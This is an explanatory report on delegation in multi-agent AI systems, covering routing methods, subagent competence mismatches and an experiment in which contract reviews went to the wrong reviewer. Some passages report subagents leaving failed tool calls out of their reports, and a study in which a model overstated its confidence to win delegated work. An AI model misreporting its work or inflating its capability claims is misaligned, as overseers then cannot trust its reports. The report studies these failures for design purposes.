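# When AI subagents return confident results for work outside their competence

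## How work is delegated to subagents, and what a competence mismatch is

In many AI systems, one model splits a job into parts and passes them to other AI agents. The orchestrator is the model or program that divides the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that receives one part and reports back. Companies use these systems to write software, search the web and answer questions from staff and customers.

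A competence mismatch occurs when a subagent lacks something its task needs, such as a document, a tool or a skill. The subagent may fail openly, or it may return a confident wrong result, one that is incorrect but well formed and shows no sign of doubt or failure. The orchestrator then has to use or reject that result, usually without access to the work behind it.

### What passes between orchestrator and subagent

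The agents run on large language models, which by themselves can only take in text (the prompt) and produce more text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how software lets a model act. The model writes a tool call, which names a function and its parameters. The surrounding program holds the credentials, runs the function, such as a web search or a database query, and can include the result in the model's next prompt. Weber defines an AI agent as a component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools.

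Delegation can use the same mechanism. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose orchestrator can only delegate or finish. It delegates by making a tool call whose arguments specify a subagent. The software starts that subagent and returns its report as the output of the call.

Systems differ in how much the central agent decides. In what Weber calls a router-worker design, a router matches each request to a task on a fixed list and invokes the worker responsible for that task. In an orchestrator-worker design, the central agent creates the subtasks and writes the workers' prompts. Both designs involve routing, which means choosing which subagent gets a task. Weber reports that these two designs were the most common among the deployed systems in one development platform's published case studies. The coding agents of four major providers use another design, in which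 a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and can call subagents as tools. Users of these coding agents see only the final result.

The brief is the set of instructions and context that the orchestrator sends with a task. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a framework for personal AI agents, calls the interface between orchestrator and subagent "fundamentally a prompt". According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with a new context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. This window contains the subagent's standing instructions, a task message that the orchestrator writes, and some background such as the project's instruction files. It does not include the user's conversation or the files that the orchestrator has already read. Two built-in subagents also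 skip the project's instruction files to save time and money, so Anthropic advises users to have any essential rule restated in the brief. The delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, likewise require every brief to be self-contained. The subagent must use its tools to find anything the orchestrator leaves out, or work without it.

A subagent returns only part of what it produces. In the system of Ruan and colleagues, its report typically contains a short summary, any files or references, and error messages if the run failed, but not the intermediate reasoning. A report may also omit obstacles the subagent encountered. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a subagent that could not open a World Bank page and did not report this to the orchestrator.

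This narrow channel is one of the main reasons for using subagents. A test run or a long search can fill an orchestrator's context window with text that it will never need again, whereas a subagent keeps that text in its own context and returns a paragraph. Anthropic also lists cost, since a cheaper model can do simple parts, and control, since a subagent can have fewer tools than its parent. Speed is another reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that launches several subagents to search in parallel. In large organisations, the division of work may follow the departments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes business units that automate their own work separately, after which an HR agent handling a new employee has to coordinate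 with IT and finance agents.

It is less clear whether delegation also makes answers more accurate. On GAIA, a test of multi-step questions that require tools, Ruan and colleagues' system solved 80% of the tasks on the first attempt, while the best competing system solved 66%. Both used Gemini-3-Flash. But *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that a single agent playing all the roles in turn could match teams built on one model, and at lower cost, because it reused computation on the text the roles shared. Those experiments relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old. Xu (2026) writes in *AI Agent Systems* that using several agents allows specialisation and cross-checking but makes coordination more complicated.

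### Four sources of competence

In this report, competence means the probability that a subagent will do a given kind of task correctly with its model, tools, information and permissions. A subagent's competence can therefore differ from one kind of task to another.

The most familiar source of competence mismatch is the underlying model. Ruan and colleagues ran their system with three different models and found that the models' ranking changed with the type of task. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 68% of the GAIA tasks and Claude 4.5 Haiku solved 61%, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Haiku solved 36% and DeepSeek 31%. Reid and colleagues call such profiles "spiky" and warn that human intuition is a poor guide to them. They give the example of an agent that flawlessly summarises the market trends in a financial report but cannot reliably read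 the report's graphs.

Tools set a different kind of limit. In a table of common agent roles, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the tester a program for running tests and the reviewer no tools. Such a reviewer can read code and comment on it, but it can only predict what happens when the code runs.

Information covers both what is in the prompt and what the subagent can look up. For one set of questions in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), the agents that extract evidence share a model, but each has a different paragraph of the source material. An agent without the relevant paragraph cannot extract the answer from it, however capable the model.

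Permissions are easy to confuse with tools, but a subagent can have a tool and still lack permission to use it on a particular file. When a subagent ran in the background, older versions of Claude Code automatically refused any of its tool calls that needed the user's approval. Ruan and colleagues describe an agent by its instruction, context, tools and model, with no separate place for permissions. *MS-Eval* has a rule against the related mistake of giving read-only subagents tasks that involve writing.

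Many apparent specialists are the same model under different prompts. Most multi-agent frameworks run all their agents on one model, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, and a Claude Code subagent uses its parent's model unless someone specifies another. In the paper's formal argument, an agent's next message is a draw from the distribution *b*(· | *p*, *h*), where *b* is the shared model, *p* is the agent's prompt and *h* is the preceding text, including any tool output. The agents can therefore differ only in their prompts and the text they see. One agent that switches prompts will produce the same distribution of transcripts as several separate agents, provided that it sees the same text, that tools give the same output for the same input, that the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history, and that the procedure for picking words is the same.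 In practice, separate subagents do not see the same text. When two specialists share a model, the only important difference between them may be what each can read and which tools each can use.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested whether a prompt alone can create expertise by instructing models to act as experts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no expert role, 68.0% with a minimal description of one and 66.3% with a long description. On open-ended tasks graded by another model, expert roles raised scores for extracting information and for science questions but lowered them for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement on science questions to better-structured answers, since the role added no facts. In one case, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3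 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematics expert.

The size of the loss may not carry over to current systems, because the models were small open ones, and those trained to reason at length gained from almost any role, relevant or not. The finding that a role can improve how an answer looks without improving its content is more likely to hold. A prompt can also contain real information, such as a company's accounting rules, but then the rules make the subagent more competent, not the job title. A label like "finance specialist" is only a capability claim, a statement of what a subagent can do. Some agent protocols share such claims in a standard form.

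### An invented example

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its staff. The orchestrator can call an HR subagent, which can open the staff handbook, and a finance subagent, which can open the payroll ledger but not the handbook. Both use the same model. An employee asks how many weeks of paid parental leave the company offers, and the orchestrator sends the question to the finance subagent, perhaps because it concerns pay. The handbook gives the figure as 16 weeks. The finance subagent returns 12, a number common in general writing about parental leave.

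| Part of the exchange | Content | Can the orchestrator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | "State how many weeks of paid parental leave a full-time employee receives. Answer in one sentence." | Yes |
| First tool call | Search of the payroll ledger for a leave policy: no match | No |
| Second tool call | Request to open the staff handbook: access denied | No |
| Report | "Full-time employees receive 12 weeks of paid parental leave." | Yes |
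| Handbook | 16 weeks | Only if it opens the handbook itself |

The report fits the brief. It is one sentence long and gives a believable number of weeks. The orchestrator would have had reason to doubt it after seeing the two failed tool calls, but those remain in the subagent's own record. The finance subagent cannot see the employee's conversation and may have no way to ask a question. Claude Code, for example, does not give subagents its tool for asking the user questions.

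Identifying the source of the failure shows how to fix it. The subagent didn't have permission to read the handbook, so it lacked the information it needed. The company could grant it access, or the orchestrator could copy the relevant passage into the brief or send the question to the HR subagent. A stronger model might report the failed access more often, but it would be no better able to find the number 16.

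### Misrouting and error are different events

Misrouting means sending a task to a less competent subagent when a more competent one was available. Either subagent could still get the task right or wrong. As an invented example, suppose the HR subagent answers 95% of leave questions correctly and the finance subagent 30%. If the assistant receives 1,000 of these questions and misroutes 100 to finance, finance would still answer about 30 correctly, and HR would get about 45 of the other 900 wrong.

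| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Right subagent (HR) | 855 questions. The subagent reads the handbook and returns 16 weeks. | 45 questions. The subagent opens an outdated edition and returns 14 weeks. |
| Wrong subagent (finance) | 30 questions. The subagent infers 16 weeks from a colleague's payroll record. | 70 questions. The subagent returns 12 weeks from general knowledge. |

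An audit of routing alone would miss 45 of the 115 wrong results, because they came from the right subagent. Checking only results would miss 30 of the 100 misrouted questions, because the results were correct, though the misrouting shows a weakness that will produce errors later. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in simulated companies, similarly records a failure inside a workflow separately from its effect on the final outcome.

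A competence mismatch can also occur without misrouting. If no subagent could open the handbook, giving the question to any of them would be a mismatch, and the orchestrator would do best to send the question to a person.

The bottom right cell is the hardest to deal with when the wrong result is plausible. The finance subagent's answer, "12 weeks", passes a format check that would have caught "12 dollars". It also isn't based on a handbook page that someone could open, whereas the HR subagent could have cited a page even if it had misread the handbook.

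Other failures are easier to notice. A crash normally produces an error message, though software has to pass it on properly. In earlier versions of Claude Code, a subagent that hit a usage limit or a repeated server error could return the error text as if it were a finding. A subagent whose tool list contained only misspelled names would start with no tools and could return a confusing result. Anthropic has since changed both behaviours, so the first case is now reported as a failure and the second subagent does not start. These repairs were possible because a program can recognise a server error or a misspelled name without judging whether an answer is true, but the answer "12 weeks" comes with no comparable signal for a program to detect.

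The orchestrator can also see a refusal. If the finance subagent had reported that it could not answer questions about leave policy, the orchestrator could have tried the HR subagent. The finance subagent could instead have returned a partial result and labeled it as one, reporting that it could not access the handbook and that 12 weeks is a common figure elsewhere. That result contains the same wrong number, but the warning gives the orchestrator a reason to look further.

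The subagent would be deliberately deceptive if it had found the figure 16 but returned 12 because a false answer served a goal it was pursuing. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues concentrated on limited capability because they judged that it caused most of the risk to organisations at the time, but they advised readers to watch research on deception. Limited capability and deception are sometimes hard to tell apart. The hypothetical finance subagent left a denied request out of its report, which misleads the orchestrator whatever the cause. The record of tool calls would show the omission but not its cause, which may only be overconfidence, meaning that the subagent's predicted success rate was higher than its actual one.

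## How a task is assigned, and how it reaches the wrong subagent

In the invented example, a question about parental leave went to a finance subagent that could not open the staff handbook. Orchestrators assign tasks by methods ranging from fixed keyword rules to auctions in which subagents bid for work. Every method needs an estimate of which subagent is likely to succeed, and the evidence behind that estimate largely determines which tasks go to the wrong subagent.

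### The ideal rule

Suppose that subagent *i* has probability *p*ᵢ(*x*) of doing task *x* correctly, that a correct result is worth *V*, and that using the subagent costs *c*ᵢ. The orchestrator should choose the subagent that maximises

*p*ᵢ(*x*)*V* − *c*ᵢ

The probability *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the subagent's competence at this particular task. If a correct answer about parental leave is worth €10, an HR subagent that succeeds 95% of the time and costs €1 has an expected net value of €8.50. A finance subagent that succeeds 30% of the time and costs €0.50 has an expected net value of €2.50. At that price, the finance subagent would be the better choice only if it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

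A confident wrong result often does harm because someone acts on it, but the rule counts it only as worthless. If that harm costs *L*, the net value becomes *p*ᵢ(*x*)*V* − (1 − *p*ᵢ(*x*))*L* − *c*ᵢ, which is positive only when *p*ᵢ(*x*) is greater than (*L* + *c*ᵢ)/(*V* + *L*). With a harm of €20, the finance subagent would need a success rate above 68% to be worth using. If its rate is 30%, the orchestrator would do better to leave the question unanswered or pass it to a person.

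Research on choosing among language models uses almost the same formula. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each model by (1 − λ)*p̂* − λ*c̃*, where *p̂* is the estimated chance of a correct answer, *c̃* is the cost on a common scale, and λ sets how much cost matters. Dividing by λ gives the rule above, with *V* equal to (1 − λ)/λ. No orchestrator knows the true probability *p*, so each method has to use a substitute, and misrouting begins when the substitute differs from *p*.

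| Method | Input | Stand-in for *p*ᵢ(*x*) | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and keywords | Words or labels in the task | 1 for the subagent in the matching rule, 0 for the rest | Take the first match |
| Similarity | Task text and each subagent's description | A similarity score | Take the highest score, sometimes only above a threshold |
| Language model choosing from a list | Task text and all descriptions | The model's own judgement of fit, usually without a number | Take the name that the model writes |
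| Trained router | Task text, after training on past outcomes | A predicted success rate | Take the highest rate, or the cheapest subagent above a threshold |
| Bidding | A bid from each subagent | The success rate that the subagent states | Take the best bid after cost |

The output is normally the name of one subagent. Some routers can also return "none of these".

### Fixed rules and keywords

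A developer writes a list of conditions and ties each one to a subagent. The router compares the incoming task with the conditions and returns the subagent for the first match, or a default if nothing matches. Such rules use almost no compute, give the same output for the same task and are easy to inspect. They fail when the words in a task do not reflect the work it requires. A rule that sends every request containing "paid" to finance would misroute the question about paid parental leave.

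*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of this weakness. Each of its 26 cases has a written description and a set of surface labels, or flags. The flags agree with the description in 16 ordinary cases but are missing or misleading in the other 10, where the description still makes the intent clear. The experiment compared a router that uses keywords and flags, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), and two simpler methods.

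| Router | 16 ordinary cases | 10 misleading cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Keywords and flags | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Word matching on the description | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Language model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The word-matching router uses no language model. It compares the words of the description with a fixed sample text for each route and gives rare words more weight. It also got every misleading case right, so the keyword router failed because it relied on the flags, not because the tasks were difficult.

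The experiment is tiny, and Chen and colleagues wrote the labels themselves and chose the misleading cases to be the worst possible for flags. There were only ten misleading cases, so a score of 0% on them is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The routers also chose among four types of action (calling a tool, running code, splitting the task up, or reasoning alone), not among subagents with different competence. The result shows how keyword routing can fail, but not how often it does in a working system.

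Some systems combine rules with a language model. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai et al., 2026) describes an IBM system for monitoring computer infrastructure that applies keyword rules first and uses a language model only if no rule matches. The model cannot correct a bad rule, because it never receives a request that a rule has already matched. On a test of 351 requests, the language model alone scored slightly higher than the combination, but 289 of those requests belonged to a single agent.

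### Similarity between task and description

A similarity router uses a small model, called an encoder, to turn each subagent's description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a task arrives, the router turns its text into a vector too, measures the angle between that vector and each stored one, and returns the subagent with the closest match. A developer can add a subagent by writing a description, without any retraining. Routing is also fast. *ADAPT* (Srun, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) measured about 14 milliseconds per request for one such router, and the time barely changed as the number of services rose from 3 to 14.

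The score measures closeness of topic, not competence. A description such as "answers questions about pay and benefits" is close to a question about paid leave whether or not the subagent can open the handbook.

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this gap, collected nearly 10,000 agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT store. Wu and colleagues ran agents on 2,952 concrete tasks, had a language model grade the results, and compared the grades with rankings based on the agents' documentation. On average, only 38% of the best search method's top five agents for a task counted as able to do it. For broad goals that did not specify a concrete task, the best figure was 23%. These percentages may be somewhat too low, because the researchers ran only 20 candidates per task and gave no credit for capable agents outside that group.

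Wu and colleagues also gave the ranking models the results of short trial runs. On 100 broad goals, three of four models improved by 0.4% to 1.6% on a measure of the top five places, and the fourth got 2.7% worse. These gains are small, though the paper describes this probing as a substantial help.

### A language model choosing from a list

Here the orchestrator's prompt contains the task and a description of every subagent, and the model writes the name of the one it selects. Salesforce's *What Is Multi-Agent Orchestration* describes a commercial version in which a "Super Agent" compares each request with the descriptions of the connected subagents and gives the best match some context, such as the user's identity or a case number. A model can use the meaning of the whole request, which is why it did well on the misleading cases in *OrchestraBench*, but it cannot recover information that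 the request lacks. Salesforce's example is an employee who types "I have a question about my account", which could concern payroll, benefits or IT access. Salesforce recommends connecting no more than seven subagents to one orchestrator.

*Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the catalogue of a deployed office assistant, which had 110 agents with 584 tools between them. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were valid with the share of valid tools that the model chose. When a request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", the models scored above 90% at every catalogue size. When a request only described the need, scores fell by 16 to 23 percentage points as the catalogue grew from 10 agents to 110, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 58% to 42%.

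Part of that decline would occur even without misrouting, because a larger catalogue contains more tools that could do the same job, and a model that picks one good tool misses more of the alternatives. But the share of chosen tools that were valid also fell, from 68% to 60%, and with the full catalogue GPT-5.4 found no valid tool for 31% of the requests. Its most common error, at 19% of its choices, was sending a specific request to a general-purpose agent.

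A common remedy is to shortlist tools by similarity and let the language model choose from the shortlist. With a shortlist of 20 tools, GPT-5.4's score rose from 42% to 53%, and its choices of an overly general agent fell to 4%. However, the model cannot pick a tool that the search left out, and the quality of the shortlist depends on the search method. A shortlist based on shared words scored 33%, worse than no shortlist, because many office tools' descriptions use the same words.

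Even with the better shortlist, about 40% of 1,435 real requests from the assistant's users received no tool that human annotators had judged valid. These requests were harder than the ones GPT-4o wrote for the main test, probably because real users make spelling mistakes, write in fragments and leave their intent unclear. The annotators also often disagreed about which of several similar tools was best. Newer models may start from a higher level, but the study's stronger models declined in much the same way as its weaker one.

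Another weakness is that the model outputs free text. In tests by Srun and colleagues, a small model called Phi-4 often added an explanation to the name it had been asked for, and the software could not use the answer. A similarity router avoids this problem because it can only return an entry from its list.

### A router trained on past outcomes

A trained router chooses a subagent based on past results instead of descriptions. Developers run many tasks through every candidate, record which candidates succeeded on each task, and train a small model to predict success from a task's text. This method comes closest to estimating *p*ᵢ(*x*) directly.

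In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built such a router to choose among eight language models that make tool calls. A small text classifier scores each model, and a calibration step converts the scores into probabilities, so that models given an 80% chance of success should succeed about 80% of the time. The router then picks the cheapest model whose probability clears a threshold. Its chosen models answered 78.3% of test queries correctly, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less.

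That is a large saving and a small gain in accuracy, which is typical of the field. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the five best differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of the best was among the simplest. It looks up the most similar past queries and picks the model that did well on them. Yet the best router on each benchmark remained 10 to 30 points below an "oracle" that is told in advance which models will answer correctly.

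*LLMRouterBench* (2026), a comparison with 33 models and 21 datasets, likewise reports that several recent routers, including commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its average scores: 48.8 for a random choice, 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for the oracle. One of the trained routers scored 61.3, so a user would have done better to send everything to the best single model.

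Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to routers learning mostly which models are strong overall, and little about which queries a strong model will get wrong and a weaker one right. On one benchmark, the 14% of queries that few models could answer produced about 65% of the gap. Using ten times as much training data, larger encoders and more thorough training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The oracle gets credit whenever any model happens to guess correctly, but repeating each query ten times and taking the majority result removed only about 7% of the gap.

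These benchmarks cover models that all receive the same information. Subagents with different tools or permissions may be easier to tell apart, because a subagent without access to the handbook will fail on most questions about leave, and a router could learn that from a modest number of examples. What the router learned would be outdated as soon as someone changed the permissions. The training data can also be wrong. If a company records a task as a success whenever the orchestrator accepted the result, every undetected error trains the router to repeat the assignment.

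### Bidding by subagents

In an auction, the orchestrator announces a task and each subagent replies with a bid, which may include a price and a stated chance of success. The orchestrator uses the stated chance in place of *p*ᵢ(*x*) and takes the best offer. Auctions are attractive because a subagent may have information that the router lacks, such as that it cannot open a certain file.

An auction can pick the wrong subagent because each bid is a capability claim, and high claims are rewarded. Suppose that HR has a 95% chance of answering the leave question and bids 90%, while finance has a 30% chance and bids 97%. At equal cost, finance wins because it overestimates its chance so badly. Economists call a related effect the winner's curse: when bidders' estimates contain errors, the winner is likely to be someone who made a large, optimistic error. Adding bidders makes this worse by raising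 the chance that one of them is badly overconfident.

*Agora* (2026) describes an auction that corrects bids for overconfidence before comparing them. On five benchmarks, it matched or beat other routers using the same models, and its gains were clearest where the agents had different strengths. The correction depends on data on the agents' past performance and can fail on unfamiliar kinds of task. The system can then fall back on the strongest agent or require a wider margin before it assigns a task to another agent.

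Better self-knowledge would not fully solve the problem if agents have a reason to exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what confidence to report, in a game that paid a fee for delegated work. In one setting, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, even though it had been told its chance of success on them was low. Most company subagents earn no such fee, so the result applies mainly to auctions that reward agents for winning.

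### Vague and overlapping descriptions

Both similarity routers and language models rely on descriptions that someone wrote, often in a hurry. There is a census of skills, the packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them, but no comparable census of subagent descriptions. The agent sees a short description of each skill at startup and uses it to decide which to load, much as an orchestrator chooses a subagent.

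Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, analysed 138,133 public skill files from 20,556 code repositories. They found at least one routing defect in 67.0% of the files. The most common defect, found in 52.3% of the files, was a description with no guidance on when to use the skill.

To see whether routing defects matter, they sampled 20,000 skills and searched the descriptions with queries based on the skills' other metadata. The right skill came first for 88.5% of those without a routing defect and 82.6% of those with one. The difference was smaller, 26.7% against 24.3%, when the queries came only from file names and paths. So most of the defects made a skill only slightly harder to find with this kind of search. The search matched words, whereas real agents usually have a language model read the descriptions. Automatic pattern checks identified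 the defects, and they could flag a description that most readers would understand.

*SkillSeam* (Kang, 2026) tested the effect of bad descriptions more directly by damaging a well-organised collection of skills. Replacing specific conditions for use with bland labels raised the number of tasks with a routing conflict from 3 of 32 to 30 of 32, although the collection already had several other defects, so the labels may not have caused the whole increase. The agent loaded nearly four times as much skill text, but its accuracy fell by only about three percentage points because it could still find the right instructions among those it had loaded. A subagent that receives a misrouted task often can't recover in this way.

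Two other tests concerned overlap between skills. In one, Kang added a second expense skill that did the same job but was worded differently. The agent started with the duplicate on 15 of 32 tasks. In half of the matched pairs of requests, its choice changed with the phrasing, for example between "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase". In the other test, two skills each claimed the same two operations. When asked to check which skill owned a task, the agent reported a conflict in 14 of 16 cases, compared with none when the claims were separate. But with the overlap, it sent only 3 of 32 ordinary tasks to the wrong skill, which could easily be chance.

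Stating what each skill is not for may not fix the problem. In a separate test by Kang, accuracy fell from 91% to 86% after such exclusions were added to a disorganised collection. The tests were small and used few models, but they suggest that a description should state a condition the router can check from the request.

### Tasks that no subagent can do

Most routing methods are designed as if at least one subagent on the list is suitable. A similarity router always finds a highest-scoring subagent, and a language model told to choose a name will normally choose one. If no subagent can open the handbook, the leave question still goes to whichever one seems the closest match.

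Some benchmarks contain the same assumption. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) presents a test in which a router chooses between a plain language model and an agent. If both fail on a question, the answer key lists the agent as the correct choice, on the grounds that it has a better chance of recovering. A router can therefore get a perfect score without identifying the questions that neither can answer.

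Srun and colleagues studied a router that sends a request to a general service when no specialist stands out. It measures the gap between the highest similarity score and the median score, and uses the general service when the gap is small. However, the gap for off-topic requests grows as specialists are added. One likely reason is chance, since the highest of 14 scores tends to lie further from the median than the highest of three. With a threshold set for three specialists, between 34% and 68% of off-topic requests reached a specialist once there were 14, depending on the encoder.

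They solve this by raising the threshold with the number of specialists *K*, according to *T*(*K*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁ ln *K*. They estimate the two constants from off-topic requests alone, aiming to keep about 90% of those requests below the threshold. With 14 specialists, the share of off-topic requests that cleared the threshold fell to between 6% and 28%. But the share of suitable requests that the router sent to the right specialist also fell, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

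That test was easier than many real cases, because the specialists covered academic subjects and the off-topic requests concerned banking and everyday matters. A question about leave is much closer to a finance subagent's description than a banking question is to an abstract algebra specialist's. *AgentGate* (2026), a benchmark with 3,200 routing cases, deliberately includes candidates with overlapping functions and requests with misleading wording.

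A "none of these" option helps only if the language model uses it well. Srun and colleagues gave six open models this option. With 14 specialists, Llama 3.1 8B used it for only 26% of off-topic requests, while Qwen3 32B used it for more than 80%. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), models had to choose a legal holding from a list that sometimes lacked the right one, and their accuracy was 10 to 19 percentage points lower than when the list always included it. Models can also decline to answer when a correct option is available. In the same study, one model, Jev, did so on 26% of such questions, whereas every generative language model did so on fewer than 8%.

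The best evidence on tasks that no candidate can do comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that none of their eight models could answer 14.3% of the test queries. Their router therefore separately estimates the probability that every model will fail, and returns the query to the calling agent if that probability is too high. It returned 9% of all queries, and about nine in ten of these were beyond every model. This caught 57% of the queries that no model could answer. The rest, about 6% of all queries, still went to a model that would get them wrong. A router like this must learn from a record of past failures, which a company with a new set of subagents will not have.

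### Requirements that appear during the work

A router chooses a subagent from the text of the task, which doesn't always state everything the task requires. Suppose an employee asks why last month's payroll total was higher than expected. In 90% of such cases the explanation is in the ledger, and the finance subagent finds it 98% of the time. In the other 10% the explanation depends on a leave rule in the handbook, and the subagent succeeds only 5% of the time. It succeeds about 89% of the time overall, so finance may well be the right choice, but more than four-fifths of its failures will come from the cases that need the handbook. No router could identify those cases from the question alone.

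The remedy has to come after assignment. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes training subagents in an assistant for Shopify merchants to return tasks they should not attempt. The subagent labels each returned task with one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the subagent lacks the capability, or the task belongs to another subagent. It also adds a short explanation, so the orchestrator can ask the user a question, choose a different subagent or give up.

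The share of acceptable responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. This share includes correct refusals, which 476 of the 4,000 test requests called for. A language model did most of the grading, and it agreed with human experts 88% of the time. The method also depends on the subagent recognising its own limits, which Xie and colleagues had to teach with thousands of examples from two business tasks.

Other designs leave less room for correction. In the reference system of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service work, a classifier assigns each user message either to one specialised component or to an out-of-scope label that triggers a refusal. Components cannot hand tasks to each other, so if a task turns out to need a different specialist halfway through, the classifier cannot reassign it until the user writes again.

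## A controlled test in which contract reviews went to the wrong reviewer

Exaggerated bids can send work to the wrong subagent, but in an experiment published in October 2026, most of the work went to the wrong one even though the usual winner's bids were close to accurate on average. Ma and colleagues, from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame, ran the experiment in one of the simulated companies in their EAIR study. An orchestrator had to pick one of three subagents to review a contract, and only one of them could open the company policies the review depended on.

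### The contract and the three reviewers

The contract was a 147-line agreement for online software at $180,000 a year, and the company had 12 hours to review it. A legal reviewer, a commercial reviewer and a generalist each sent the orchestrator a bid rating their own capability, without seeing the others' bids. The orchestrator picked one reviewer and condensed its report into a fixed summary form. An approval agent then decided what to do with the contract after seeing only that summary.

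Ma and colleagues planted three defects in the contract, each of which broke a company policy.

| Subject of the clause | Contract | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of non-renewal | 90 days | At most 60 days |
| Cap on liability | Three months | At least 12 months |
| Location of data | Any subprocessor (an outside firm that handles the data) in any country, with "commercially reasonable safeguards" | European Economic Area only, unless the company has standard contractual clauses, a transfer impact assessment and its data protection officer's written approval |

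The third defect was decisive. Its wording was unremarkable, so a reviewer had to look up the policy to establish that the defect broke it. Only the legal reviewer had the tool to search the policy database.

The prompts pushed the orchestrator towards speed. According to its instructions, meeting the deadline was its main performance measure for the quarter, an earlier missed deadline was on record, and 85% of the budget for specialists was gone. There was no verified list of the reviewers' capabilities. The orchestrator also learned that the generalist had written twelve well-received contract summaries, though these were not legal reviews. The legal reviewer's prompt led it to hedge, mention a backlog and quote a realistic estimate of several days. The generalist had incentives to stay busy and act quickly, but none of the prompts suggested deception.

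The test covered ten models from seven vendors, none of them Anthropic or Google. Each model ran three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 240 runs, and only the random seed changed between repeats. The same model played all five agents in a run. Each model also did each reviewer's job alone three times, without competition or pressure. Ma and colleagues used these 90 solo reviews as a measure of competence to compare with the bids.

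### How often the orchestrator chose wrongly

The orchestrator sent 91 of the 240 contracts to the legal reviewer and misrouted the other 149 (62.1%), sending 137 (57.1%) to the generalist and 12 to the commercial reviewer.

The misrouting rate ranged from 16.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra (4 of 24 contracts) to 91.7% for Mistral Large 3 (22 of 24). GPT-5.5 misrouted 5 contracts, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 misrouted 9 each. Six models, including Mistral Large 3, misrouted between 19 and 22. Another of the six was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did much worse than the older V3.2. Each model played both the orchestrator and the reviewers, so a low rate could reflect better choices by the orchestrator or more informative bids from the reviewers.

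The 62.1% is the misrouting rate in this test, not an estimate of how often misrouting happens in real companies. Every run used the same contract, which Ma and colleagues built around a clause that two of the three reviewers could not properly judge, and the prompts gave the orchestrator several reasons to avoid the slow specialist. The 95% interval for the overall rate, 55.8% to 68.0%, covers only chance variation between runs of this test. The overall rate also depends on the mix of conditions, since the rate was 76.7% in the baseline condition and 20.0% without time pressure.

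### What the wrong reviewer missed

The legal reviewer's mean score for detecting the decisive clause was 84.1%, and the generalist's was 35.4%. Each review could earn a full point, nothing, or half a point for flagging the clause as a concern without identifying the policy conflict. Ma and colleagues describe the percentages as the share of reviews that caught the clause, but they include this half credit. They correspond to 76.5 points from 91 legal reviews and 48.5 points from 137 generalist reviews, so both totals must include half points.

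The reviewers fully detected the clause in only 75 of the 240 runs. The legal reviewer must account for at least 62 of those, because it earned 76.5 points in 91 reviews, and 62 full points and 29 half points make exactly 76.5. That leaves at most 13 for the other two reviewers, so the generalist fully detected the clause in fewer than 10% of its reviews. The generalist must also have earned half a point in at least 71 reviews, so more than half the time it noticed that something was worrying but did not identify the rule that the clause broke.

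Differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap between the reviewers. The four models that misrouted least supplied 69 of the 91 legal reviews, and they may also be better at reading contracts.

Most of the incomplete reviews still left some warning for the approval agent. Besides the 75 runs with full detection, 126 runs had a summary that kept some signal of risk. In another 33, the summary lost the signal but the approval agent stopped the contract anyway. In the last 6, or 2.5% of all runs, the failure passed through every stage, including approval. The approval agent may also have signed some contracts despite a warning, but Ma and colleagues do not report signing as a separate outcome.

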